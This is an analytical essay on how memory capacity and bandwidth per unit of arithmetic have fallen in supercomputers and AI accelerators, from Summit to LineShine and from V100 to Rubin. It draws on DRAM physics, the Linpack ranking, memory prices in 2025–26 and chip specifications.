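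HBM per 64-bit FLOP/s fell only slightly in the six years from Summit to El Capitan. Summit had 0.0022 bytes per FLOP/s, Frontier has 0.0023 and El Capitan has 0.0020. Nearly all of the fall in total memory per FLOP/s came from the reduction in ordinary DRAM, which made up 84 percent of Summit's memory, half of Frontier's and none of El Capitan's.

This matters for AI training, which depends mainly on the memory next to the accelerators. A reader who looked only at total memory would conclude that El Capitan has a seventh of Summit's capacity relative to its speed, but its accelerators have nearly as much fast memory per FLOP/s as Summit's did. (All of this is in 64-bit arithmetic.)

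Of the three fastest machines, LineShine has the most total memory per FLOP/s but by far the least HBM per FLOP/s, at 0.0005 bytes. In 16-bit arithmetic, El Capitan has 0.0003 bytes of HBM per FLOP/s by Livermore's figures, more than twice LineShine's value, even though El Capitan's 16-bit peak is more than 50% higher.

LineShine combines its large memory with less emphasis on low-precision arithmetic. On a version of Linpack that allows lower precision, it runs 3.6 times as fast as on the standard test, while El Capitan runs 9.2 times as fast. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes the smaller gain to LineShine's CPU-only design, which lacks dedicated low-precision accelerators. A model too large for LineShine's HBM can still use a large pool of slower memory on the same node, though it will run somewhat more slowly.

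### Memory per core and bandwidth per FLOP/s

The 28-machine study by Khan, Sim and colleagues began as an Oak Ridge report by Sim and colleagues, which covered one fewer machine and one fewer year. In the 28-machine study, memory per core averaged 0.7 gigabytes for the sixteen heterogeneous machines, which combine different kinds of processor, and 1.3 gigabytes for the other twelve.

Memory per core fell much less than memory per FLOP/s between the K computer and Summit. The K computer had 2 gigabytes for each of its 705,024 cores, and Summit had 1.17 gigabytes for each of its 2.4 million (counting the GPUs' cores), about 40 percent less. But peak speed per core rose from 16 gigaFLOP/s (a gigaFLOP/s is 10^9 FLOP/s) to an average of 84. Memory per FLOP/s of peak speed therefore fell ninefold, from 0.125 bytes to 0.014.

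The memory-per-core column in the study's table of machines also conflicts with the study's text. According to the text, only three machines had more than 2 gigabytes per core, but the table lists Summit at 9.64 and TaihuLight at 16. Dividing total memory by total cores gives 1.17 for Summit and 0.12 for TaihuLight. Counting only Summit's CPU cores gives 13.9, which doesn't match the table either. The K computer's entry, 2.00, is correct, so the problem may be confined to the heterogeneous machines. Total memory capacity and total speed are safer to use.

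In the study, the highest ratio of memory bandwidth to peak speed among the top five machines fell from 1.2 bytes per FLOP in 2009 (BlueGene/L) to 0.13 in 2019 (Summit), although the table lists Sierra slightly higher, at 0.14. No machine that entered the top five after 2011 exceeded 0.5. The highest ratio fell about 20 percent a year, so bandwidth was falling behind arithmetic nearly as fast as memory capacity was.

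LineShine has about 8 terabytes per second of HBM bandwidth per node, or 0.07 bytes per FLOP, roughly half of Summit's ratio. Its memory capacity per FLOP is about a third of Summit's.

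## Why arithmetic outgrew memory

After 2004, memory in the top ten supercomputers grew by about 52 percent a year instead of doubling. Peak speed kept growing by about 90 percent a year, even though processor clocks stalled at the same time. Kogge and Resnick call 2004 a "perfect storm" because chip designers ran into limits on heat, voltage, wiring and the economics of memory chips almost at once.

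### Memory chips stopped growing so fast

A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell made of one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor is charged for a 1 and empty for a 0. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and a long wire that many cells share. To read a bit, the chip closes the switch and senses how far the voltage on the wire moves. Reading drains the capacitor, so the chip has to write the bit back.

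The capacitor is the hard part of a memory cell to shrink. In a processor, smaller transistors have less capacitance, so they switch faster. A memory cell has to keep its capacitance, because a weak charge would barely move the voltage on the shared wire. Capacitance grows with the area of the capacitor's plates and shrinks as the insulator between them gets thicker. Manufacturers can thin the insulator only so far before charge leaks through it, so they preserve plate area by building the capacitor as a tall, narrow cylinder. A cylinder half as wide has to be twice as tall to hold the same charge. That makes it four times as slender, and very slender cylinders are difficult to make.

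The number of bits on a chip also depends on how tightly the cells fit together and how large the die (the piece of silicon) is. Engineers measure cell area in units of F², where F is half the smallest spacing between wires. By Kogge and Resnick's account, the DRAM cell had shrunk from about 12F² to 6F² by 2014, which left little to gain because 4F² is the minimum for a cell under a grid of wires. Dies had also stopped growing and begun to shrink, for economic reasons. Growth in capacity per chip slowed from quadrupling about every three years (59 percent a year) to doubling about every four (19 percent a year).

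Growth in memory capacity per die has since slowed further. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that 8-gigabit dies appeared in 2014 and that a fourfold increase from that size will take more than ten years, which means growth of less than 15 percent a year.

Buyers could have made up for slower growth in chip capacity by adding chips faster, but the figures suggest they kept adding them at about the same rate. When memory doubled every year and chip capacity grew by 59 percent, the number of chips in the largest memories must have grown by about 26 percent a year. When memory grew by 52 percent and chip capacity by 19 percent, the number of chips grew by about 28 percent. On these numbers, slower growth in chip capacity explains the entire slowdown after 2004. The inputs are rough, and an error of a few percentage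 points would spoil the match, but no other cause fits both the size and the date of the change so closely.

From the K computer in 2011 to LineShine in 2026, by contrast, the leading machine's memory grew by 16 percent a year, hardly faster than capacity per die, so the number of dies probably grew very little. Cost is one likely reason. According to Ma and Patterson, the price per gigabyte of DDR4, an ordinary type of DRAM, fell to 0.54 of its 2022 level by 2025. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about 23 percent more memory each year. McCalpin (2021), in *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems*, found that peak speed per processor socket was rising by 50 to 60 percent a year. If socket prices held steady, a centre that divided its spending between processors and memory in constant proportions would have seen its memory per FLOP fall by about a fifth every year. Three years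 of prices are a small sample, but they suggest that the ratio could fall without anyone deciding to spend a smaller share of the budget on memory.

### Contacts, power and stacked memory

Processors reach their memory through metal contacts on the chip, and the number of contacts has grown far more slowly than the number of transistors. Kogge and Resnick found that conventional packaging gained about 1,500 contacts every five years, and that only a third to a half of a chip's contacts carry signals (the rest supply power and ground).

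They compare this with Rent's rule, a pattern first observed in IBM computers of the 1960s. It relates the number of connections T that a circuit needs to its number of logic gates G:

T = t × G^p

where t and p are constants and p was originally between 0.5 and 0.8. By this rule, a circuit with ten times as many gates needs three to six times as many connections. In the industry's projections for microprocessors, p was only about 0.2, so a tenfold increase in transistors brought about 1.6 times as many contacts.

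This restricts capacity as well as bandwidth. Designers can connect more memory chips to existing wires, but each chip adds capacitance, which increases power use and, as McCalpin notes, makes high signal rates very hard to reach. Giving the extra chips their own wires requires more contacts, and McCalpin writes in his slide on the subject, "Pins cost money!" Optical links could connect memory farther away, but distance adds delay. In *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing*, Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues (2023) calculate that at three to four metres, the light's travel time alone exceeds the time ordinary memory takes to begin answering a request.

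Power matters mainly for moving data, since idle memory draws much less. Kogge and Resnick put the energy of reading DDR4 memory at 39 picojoules per bit, or about 2,500 for a 64-bit number. The American exascale programme's target was 20 picojoules per operation for the whole machine, so fetching one number from memory would take as much energy as the target allowed for 125 operations. McCalpin estimated that a year's power cost 5 to 7 percent of a processor's purchase price, so the electricity bill is not decisive. The tighter limit is how much heat a single package can shed.

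High-bandwidth memory gets around the shortage of contacts by stacking DRAM dies and connecting them vertically through metal-filled holes in the silicon. The stack sits close enough to the processor for more than a thousand very short wires to connect them, compared with the 64 data wires of an ordinary memory module. Ma and Patterson list the largest stack in each generation. The last column here, calculated from their figures, shows the time to read a full stack once.

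| Generation | Year | Pins | Dies per stack | Capacity, gibibytes | Bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Time to read, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 4 | 4 | 128 | 34 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 8 | 8 | 307 | 28 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 12 | 24 | 461 | 56 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 12 | 24 | 819 | 31 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 16 | 48 | 1,254 | 41 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 | 2,048 | 34 |

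Capacity and bandwidth both grew sixteenfold in thirteen years, or 24 percent a year. Denser dies quadrupled capacity, and taller stacks quadrupled it again. Taller stacks are harder to make and package, and Ma and Patterson give this as one reason HBM's price per gigabyte rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DRAM got cheaper.

They also compare a 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack with a 64-gigabyte module of DDR5, the current ordinary DRAM. The stack delivers 32 times the bandwidth but holds a quarter less and draws 40 watts instead of 12. For each watt, HBM moves ten times as much data but stores about a fifth as much. Space for stacks is also limited, because they have to sit along the edge of the processor. Nvidia's V100 had four stacks and its Rubin chip has eight.

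Designers who replace ordinary DRAM with HBM, as El Capitan's did, give up capacity for speed. This can explain much of the fall in memory ratios between Summit and El Capitan, but not the change in 2004, before HBM existed.

### More arithmetic units on each chip

Processor designers hit their own barrier in 2004, but they found a way past it. The power a circuit gives off as heat is

P = a × C × F × V²

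where a is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, C its capacitance, F the clock frequency and V the voltage. Suppose a new generation of transistors is smaller by a factor S in every direction. A given area then holds S² times as many transistors, each with 1/S of the capacitance. If designers raise the frequency by S and lower the voltage by S, the changes cancel out (S² × 1/S × S × 1/S² = 1), and the chip is faster without being hotter.

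Around 2004, voltage could not go much lower without hurting the transistors' performance. With voltage fixed, heat per unit of area rises in each generation by the square of the factor by which transistors shrink, so it doubles for a typical factor of 1.4. Chips were already giving off about 100 watts, near the limit of cheap air cooling, and clock speeds stopped rising at about 3 gigahertz. The change surprised the industry. Kogge and Resnick show that its 2006 roadmap still implied 20-gigahertz clocks by 2012.

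Transistors kept shrinking, however, and designers spent the extra ones on more arithmetic units. McCalpin breaks peak speed down into clock frequency, operations per cycle in each core, and number of cores. After 2004 the second and third factors did the work. Intel's Knights Landing, a processor with many simple cores, is an example. Domke, Matsumura and colleagues (2019), in *Double-precision FPUs in High-Performance Computing*, give it 64 cores, each able to do 32 operations per cycle in 64-bit arithmetic, at 1.3 gigahertz. That makes

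64 × 32 × 1.3 × 10^9 = 2.66 × 10^12 FLOP/s

at a clock rate lower than that of many processors from before 2004. Its node in their study had 112 gibibytes of memory, or 0.045 bytes per FLOP/s. An ordinary server in the same study, with two conventional processors and 24 cores in total, had 256 gibibytes and 0.4 bytes per FLOP/s. The many-core chip had nearly four times the arithmetic and less than half the memory.

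Its sister chip, Knights Mill, has units meant for neural networks in place of half of each core's vector hardware. This raised peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic from 5.3 to 13.8 teraFLOP/s, so memory per FLOP fell even though the node still had 112 gibibytes. Arithmetic sped up even more on GPUs, and by Ma and Patterson's figures, the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022.

Arithmetic units are on the processor die, so each new manufacturing process makes room for more of them. Main memory is on separate chips that the machine's builder has to buy and connect. Parallelism made up for stalled clock speeds, but it did not make arithmetic grow faster than it had before 2004. Without it, arithmetic would have slowed along with memory, and memory per FLOP might have fallen much less.

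### What the ranking rewards

Linpack, the test behind the TOP500 ranking, uses an n-by-n matrix, so the memory it needs grows as n² while the number of operations grows as n³. For runs of a fixed length, memory therefore needs to grow only as the two-thirds power of speed. If speed rises by 90 percent a year, memory per FLOP/s can fall by 19 percent a year while the run time stays the same. The growth rates of memory and speed after 2004 imply a similar fall of 20 percent a year.

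LineShine illustrates how little a shortage of memory would hurt a machine's rank. It reached 80 percent of its peak on Linpack. Suppose that moving data accounted for all the lost time, and that this time grows as n², where n is the matrix dimension. With half the memory, n would have to be 29 percent smaller, and LineShine would still reach about 74 percent of peak, lowering its score by 8 percent. Halving the arithmetic units instead would lower the score by about 44 percent, so anyone who wants a high rank and has to cut something will cut memory.

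Kogge and Resnick quote Jack Dongarra, who helped write Linpack, warning that designing for it can lead to "choices that are wrong for the real application mix". In his Turing Award lecture, which The Next Platform's *Compute Is Easy, Memory Is Harder And Harder* reports, he described current machines as overprovisioned with arithmetic relative to their bandwidth. He attributed this to the way centres build their machines rather than to Linpack. They use commodity processors, accelerators and networks, and have little say in how manufacturers design them. He thought Japan did better because its computer architects worked more closely with the people who write the applications.

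Managers may also find it easier to get government funding for more FLOP/s than for more memory, because they can promise a place on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers. More petabytes of DRAM have no selling point that simple. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about motives, and minutes of actual purchasing decisions would be much better evidence than the existence of the list.

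The timing also suggests that the ranking was not a main cause. The list began in 1993, and the memory ratio was probably rising over the list's first eleven years. Once memory had become the expensive part for other reasons, Linpack probably let centres economise on it without losing their rank.

### Did programs need the old ratio?

Falling memory per FLOP harms science only if programs need the missing memory. Matsuoka and colleagues include "Next-Generation Systems Need More Memory per Core!" in their list of myths. They write that scientists warned about memory shortages with every new generation of machines, yet many programs can keep the cores busy with a fairly small set of data. These programs fetch the rest when they need it, or recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. Matsuoka and colleagues consider much of the demand for large memories a wasteful holdover from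 when memory was plentiful.

Matsuoka and colleagues wrote to provoke discussion, using what they call healthy exaggeration, and they give no measurements of how much memory programs use. A simple calculation partly supports them. A weather simulation divides space into a three-dimensional grid and advances in time steps. Halving the distance between grid points gives eight times as many points and usually requires time steps half as long, so the arithmetic grows sixteenfold while the memory grows only eightfold. For runs that take the same time, memory therefore has to grow as the three-quarters power of speed, and a machine a thousand times faster needs about 180 times the memory.

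With speed growing at 90 percent a year, such a program could tolerate a 15 percent annual fall in the memory ratio. After ten years it would need a fifth of the original ratio. The growth rates after 2004 imply a fall of 20 percent a year, which would leave it with about a ninth. The one-byte rule was therefore bound to come to overstate the memory this kind of work needs, but the ratio fell faster than the need did.

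Other programs need just as much memory however fast the processors are. The Graph500 benchmark, which Kogge and Resnick describe, builds a huge network of points and links and then traces every point reachable from a random starting point. It does almost no floating-point arithmetic, but the network has to fit in memory. The benchmark's "large" problem takes about 140 terabytes and its "huge" one takes 1,126. Very few machines had managed even the large one by 2014.

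Records of memory use on working machines are hard to interpret because users adapt to the memory they have. Linpack is an extreme case. LineShine's record run filled 87 percent of its memory because its operators chose n to fit, and on a machine with half the memory they would have run a problem half as large that filled the same share. Low use can mislead too. A scientist may spread a job over many nodes to finish sooner, leaving most of each node's memory empty, or may have given up years ago on a finer grid that would not fit. Matsuoka and colleagues observe that most of the gain from large machines has come from enlarging the problem in step with the number of nodes, so that each node has the same amount of work. Programs written this way will appear to have enough memory, however much each node has.

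A better test would remove some of one resource and rerun the same programs. Domke and colleagues came close to doing this for arithmetic. They took 20 small programs that computing centres use to represent real scientific applications when choosing machines, and ran them on Knights Landing and on Knights Mill, which has about a third less 64-bit arithmetic capacity. The programs ran about as fast on both, which is fairly good evidence that these applications had arithmetic to spare. A machine can therefore have few bytes per FLOP/s because it has more FLOP/s than its programs can use. The test did not show how much memory the programs could have done without.

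### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory is still in demand, at least for AI. DRAM prices per gigabit were nearly flat through the first three quarters of 2025 and then rose steeply, according to data in TechRadar's *DRAM prices set to almost double by March 2026*. In February, the market researcher TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, 2026). It later forecast further rises of 13 to 18 percent for server memory in the third quarter (DRAMeXchange) and 10 to 15 percent for conventional DRAM in the fourth (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). Even without the second quarter, these rises would multiply the price by about two and a half.

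The three large manufacturers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, had moved production lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM for AI accelerators. According to Jishnu and Ansari (2026), *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, analysts in January expected Samsung's price for conventional DRAM to rise from $0.36 to an average of $0.79 per gigabit in 2026, or about $6.30 per gigabyte. The article gives the prices "per bit", but they only make sense per gigabit. The analysts expected Samsung's HBM prices to rise by only 8 percent. That month, as TrendForce's *Server DRAM Margins Top HBM, Price Forecast Up* noted, ordinary server memory became more profitable than HBM, which gave manufacturers a reason to shift some capacity back.

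These prices reflect scarcity much more than the difficulty of making smaller capacitors. SK hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). That is a margin of 80 percent, so its costs were a fifth of what customers paid. IDC (2026), another market researcher, attributes the shortage both to AI demand and to manufacturers deliberately limiting how much supply they add.

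The shortage came two decades after the memory ratio began to fall, so it doesn't explain the earlier decline, but it could affect the machines that centres and companies are planning now. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would take up 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total spending rose by half. If so, their spending on memory would more than double and their spending on everything else would fall by 9 percent. So far, these buyers had responded to high prices by spending less on other things rather than by doing without memory.

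Forecasts of how long the memory shortage will last vary widely. SK hynix has warned that it could persist through 2030. Chen's *Samsung* (2026) reports that Samsung expects it to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to continue through 2028. Both companies profit when customers believe this and sign long contracts, and both have been signing them, with SK hynix committing more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026) describes investors' opposite worry, that new factories will cause an oversupply. TrendForce's price forecasts are between the two. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that quarterly price rises will shrink to between 0 and 5 percent by the second half of 2027, and that HBM4 will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit that year. At that price,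 a 48-gigabyte stack would cost about $1,150 to $2,100.

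## Memory and arithmetic in AI chips and clusters

AI chips used more than 90 percent of the high-bandwidth memory produced in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Most of the largest clusters built from these chips have never appeared on the TOP500 list, so it is a poor guide to the machines companies use to train large models.

### What the TOP500 leaves out

Companies have little reason to enter their clusters in the TOP500 list. As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, entry is voluntary, and running Linpack takes machines and engineers away from more profitable work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* indicates how much the list omits. It estimates that 1.9 million GPUs existed by the end of 2025 in a single Nvidia product, the GB200, which combines B200 GPUs with a CPU. At 40 teraFLOP/s per GPU in 64-bit arithmetic, these chips had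 a combined peak of 76 exaFLOP/s. All 500 machines on the November 2026 list together reached 19.57 exaFLOP/s on Linpack, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Peak speed always exceeds Linpack speed, but by too little to explain this nearly fourfold gap.

Only 27 new systems entered the TOP500 list, a record low (TOP500, 2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres taking up new hardware, while ServerNews describes a mature market in which the leaders keep their places. Shilov's explanation is plausible, because 58 percent of the listed systems have accelerators and their owners compete with AI companies for chips and memory. But a count of new entries doesn't show whether a centre failed to get chips, had no budget, or bought a machine and didn't report it.

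The ranking also depends on 64-bit arithmetic, while AI models train mostly in 16 or 8 bits and increasingly in 4. LineShine beats El Capitan on Linpack, but TOP500 lists it at 7.92 exaFLOP/s on the lower-precision version, less than half of El Capitan's score. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought LineShine's first place might reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its standing in AI.

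Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, objects to the list's rules because they forbid the Ozaki scheme. This method splits each 64-bit number into shorter pieces, multiplies the pieces on fast low-precision hardware and adds up the results. It is as accurate as ordinary 64-bit hardware and much faster. A chip like the B300, which has hardly any 64-bit hardware, therefore looks slower on the list than it would be for anyone using the method.

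### Nvidia's chips from V100 to Rubin

The specifications of individual chips are a better starting point. The table below uses the manufacturers' published figures for Nvidia's main data-centre chips since 2018, AMD's MI355X and Google's Ironwood TPU. Nvidia says that Rubin, the newest, is in full production. All speeds are for dense arithmetic. Manufacturers often advertise higher speeds, but a chip reaches them only when it can skip zeros in a prescribed pattern, which most training does not do.

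| Chip and year | HBM, gigabytes | Bandwidth, terabytes per second | 16-bit teraFLOP/s | 8-bit teraFLOP/s | 4-bit teraFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2018 | 32 | 0.9 | 125 | | |
| A100, 2020 | 80 | 2.0 | 312 | 624 | 1,248 |
| H100, 2022 | 80 | 3.35 | 990 | 1,980 | |
| H200, 2024 | 141 | 4.8 | 990 | 1,980 | |
| B200, 2024 | 192 | 8 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B300, 2025 | 288 | 8 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
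| Rubin, 2026 | 288 | 22 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| AMD MI355X, 2025 | 288 | 8 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Google Ironwood, 2025 | 192 | 7.4 | 2,307 | 4,614 | |

The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit rates are for integer arithmetic, which is of little use in training. The B300 row describes the version in Nvidia's GB300 racks, which is slightly faster than the version in ordinary servers. Nvidia advertises 50 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic for running models on Rubin, and 35 for training.

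Dividing memory by speed gives very small numbers, so the next table uses bytes per million FLOP/s. A value of 100 equals 0.0001 bytes per FLOP/s. The last three columns replace bytes with the number of values that fit in memory at each precision.

| Chip | Bytes, 16-bit | Bytes, 8-bit | Bytes, 4-bit | Values, 16-bit | Values, 8-bit | Values, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 256 | | | 128 | | |
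| A100 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| H100 | 81 | 40 | | 40 | 40 | |
| H200 | 142 | 71 | | 71 | 71 | |
| B200 | 85 | 43 | 21 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| B300 | 115 | 58 | 19 | 58 | 58 | 38 |
| Rubin | 72 | 16 | 8 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| AMD MI355X | 115 | 58 | 29 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Google Ironwood | 83 | 42 | | 42 | 42 | |

At 16-bit precision, the ratio of memory to arithmetic speed has clearly dropped only once, between the A100 and the H100, when speed tripled and memory stayed at 80 gigabytes. Since then the ratio has gone up and down. It rose from the H100 to the B300, as memory grew 3.6-fold in three years and 16-bit speed only 2.5-fold. AMD and Google ended up with almost the same ratio as Nvidia. AMD's MI355X matches the B300, and Google's Ironwood is within a few percent of the B200.

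Even the drop before 2022 looks smaller when measured from the first versions of the chips. Nvidia first sold the V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory, which is the version in Summit, and the A100 with 40. Both versions had 128 bytes per million FLOP/s. The H100's ratio was 37 percent lower than that, but 68 percent lower than the ratio for the later versions in the table.

A manufacturer can also change the ratio a good deal without a new processor, as these versions show. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and, as Epoch AI notes, 76 percent more memory. Chips also don't always carry as much memory as their HBM generation allows. By Ma and Patterson's figures, eight of the largest HBM3E stacks would hold 384 gibibytes, twice the B200's capacity. Taller stacks cost more, so a low ratio on a particular chip can reflect what Nvidia could buy that year or thought customers would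 pay for.

Nvidia's Rubin has no more memory than the B300, but its memory bandwidth is 2.75 times as high. It can therefore read its entire memory in 13 milliseconds, while the B300 takes 36.

### How much of the fall is shorter numbers?

If each chip is judged at the lowest precision in the table, the decline looks dramatic. The V100 has 256 bytes per million FLOP/s at 16 bits and Rubin has 8 at 4 bits, a 31-fold fall in eight years. But a 4-bit number takes up a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one. The V100 can hold 16 billion 16-bit numbers and Rubin 576 billion 4-bit numbers. Divided by speed, that is

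V100: 16 × 10^9 ÷ (125 × 10^12) = 128 per million FLOP/s

Rubin: 576 × 10^9 ÷ (35,000 × 10^12) = 16 per million FLOP/s

so stored numbers per FLOP/s fell about eightfold. A factor of four in the apparent decline came from measuring memory in bytes while the numbers got shorter. On the B300 the correction matters even more, because its apparent fall is 13-fold and the corrected one only 3.3-fold.

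The correction works neatly when halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives as a rough rule. The A100, H100, B200 and MI355X follow the rule exactly, so each has the same value in every column that counts stored numbers. But the B300, which Nvidia gave extra 4-bit hardware, is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. On these two chips, low precision reduces even the count of stored numbers per FLOP/s, because part of the speedup comes from devoting more of the chip to one format.

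Tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced with the V100 and which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, had the same effect on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that chips with tensor cores were on average about 8 times as fast at 16 bits as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and that the H100 was about 15 times as fast. The same memory holds only twice as many 16-bit numbers as 32-bit ones, so moving a program on the H100 from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores cuts the amount of numbers it can store per FLOP/s by a factor of more than seven.

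Price comparisons can hide the same shift. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 and did 17 times as much computation per dollar, which implies that the H100 is about a hundred times faster. The P100 did about 21 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits. The H100 is 47 times faster than that at 16 bits and 94 times faster at 8 bits, so the comparison appears to set the H100's 8-bit speed against the P100's 16-bit speed. Memory per dollar fell slightly, from 16 gigabytes for $5,700 with the P100 to 80 gigabytes for $34,000 with the H100.

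Counting stored numbers slightly overstates the benefit of low precision for training. A chip that multiplies in 8 or 4 bits usually has to store some of the same quantities in longer formats too, because rounding would otherwise erase the small adjustments to each parameter. For training, the right correction is probably somewhere between the columns for bytes and those for stored numbers.

This source of decline is also running out. Epoch AI writes that common AI formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have "little or no room to shrink further". If so, future falls in bytes per FLOP/s will have to come from arithmetic speed growing faster than memory at a fixed precision, or from more of the specialised hardware in the B300 and Rubin.

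### Published growth rates

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) published the best-known figures for AI hardware in *AI and Memory Wall*. They fitted lines to about twenty years of data, starting with the R10000, a processor from the 1990s. Peak server FLOP/s grew by a factor of 3.0 every two years, DRAM bandwidth by 1.6, and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. Over twenty years, peak FLOP/s grew about 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold.

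These are growth rates of 73, 26 and 18 percent a year, so memory bandwidth per FLOP fell by 27 percent a year. Kogge and Resnick's figure for supercomputers is close, at 25 percent, but it is for memory capacity, not bandwidth. Gholami and colleagues found that the memory capacity of a single GPU doubled every two years. With arithmetic growing at the same 73 percent a year, capacity per FLOP fell by only 18 percent a year.

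The table compares their rates with those from other series. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Source and what it measures | Growth in arithmetic, per year | Growth in memory, per year | Change in memory per FLOP/s, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues, bandwidth | 73% | 26% | −27% |
| Gholami and colleagues, capacity of one GPU | 73% | 41% | −18% |
| Ma and Patterson, bandwidth, 64-bit, 2012 to 2022 | 55% | 33% | −14% |
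| Epoch AI, bandwidth, 32-bit, 2010 to 2023 | 35% | 18% | −12% |
| Epoch AI, capacity, 32-bit, 2010 to 2023 | 35% | 19% | −12% |

The series that hold precision constant have the slowest declines. Ma and Patterson report that the bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs grew 17-fold while their 64-bit speed grew 80-fold. Epoch AI studied 47 AI chips and found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory capacity doubled every four years. At those rates, memory per FLOP/s takes more than five years to halve, compared with 2.4 years on the supercomputer trend. Epoch AI's range for the doubling time of capacity is three to six years, which would mean that memory per FLOP/s falls by between 7 and 17 percent a year.

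Numerical precision may explain much of the gap between Gholami and colleagues' estimate and the others. They write that the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic raised the computing power of AI chips more than tenfold. If their curve includes that jump, computing power would have grown about 6,000-fold in twenty years without it, or 2.4-fold every two years, and bandwidth per FLOP would have fallen by 18 percent a year instead of 27 percent. The remaining difference could easily come from the choice of chips and years.

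Epoch AI's growth rates for arithmetic vary just as much, depending on what they include. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second grow by around 20 percent a year, with tensor cores and shorter number formats counted separately. It gives 36 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic, again excluding the gain from tensor cores. Its estimate for overall machine-learning performance per chip since 2015 is about 60 percent a year. Over ten years, these rates would make a chip 6, 22 or 110 times as fast. Memory that doubles every four years grows 5.7-fold in the same time, so memory per FLOP/s would stay almost level, fall by about three quarters, or fall by 95 percent. This calculation is only a rough guide because the rates cover different periods, but it shows that a claim about the memory trend for AI chips means very little without a stated precision.

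Epoch AI's 2023 series also ends before the large increases in memory on the H200, B200 and B300. From the 32-gigabyte V100 to the B300, capacity grew by 37 percent a year and 16-bit speed by 53 percent, so the ratio of memory to speed fell by 11 percent a year. That is about the same decline as in Epoch AI's series, even though both capacity and speed grew much faster. These are Nvidia's flagship chips, while Epoch AI's sample includes lesser ones. Extending the comparison to Rubin raises the decline to 15 percent a year at 16 bits. At 4 bits, with memory measured by how many numbers it can store, the decline is 23 percent a year, almost the old supercomputer rate. Adding one chip changes the result this much because there are so few generations to compare.

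### The memory of a whole cluster

The largest models have not fit on a single chip for years. Gholami and colleagues found that every two years between 2018 and 2022, the parameter counts of large language models grew 410-fold while the memory of a GPU doubled. Developers made up the difference by splitting each model across many chips.

Adding chips increases total memory but leaves the ratio of memory to arithmetic unchanged, because both grow in the same proportion. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. Gholami and colleagues' growth factor for bandwidth is less than 1.3 a year, so most of the growth in the total came from building more chips. Epoch AI calculates the total by multiplying each quarter's shipments by the bandwidth of each type of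 chip. The hardest part is separating the H100 from the H200, which Nvidia reports together. Some chips also come in versions with different bandwidths, and varying the assumed versions gives a range of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second.

Colossus, the cluster that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, gives an idea of the memory available to one developer. In 2025 the company put its size at 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GPUs of the GB200 type. With 192 gigabytes for each of the last group, its HBM came to

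150,000 × 80 + 50,000 × 141 + 30,000 × 192 = 24.8 million gigabytes

or 24.8 petabytes. That is more than four times El Capitan's 5.8 petabytes and about twice the combined HBM of El Capitan, Frontier and LineShine. The 30,000 newest GPUs alone have as much memory as El Capitan.

LineShine compares especially badly on HBM, with 1.45 petabytes. According to Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, each of its processors has eight 4-gigabyte stacks, no more per stack than the first generation of HBM offered in 2013. A B300 also has eight stacks, but each holds 36 gigabytes. Including ordinary DRAM, LineShine has 13.1 petabytes of memory, about half as much as Colossus has in HBM alone. Colossus also has ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s has 2 terabytes of it, and if xAI's servers have the same amount, Colossus's H100s and H200s can use another 50 petabytes.

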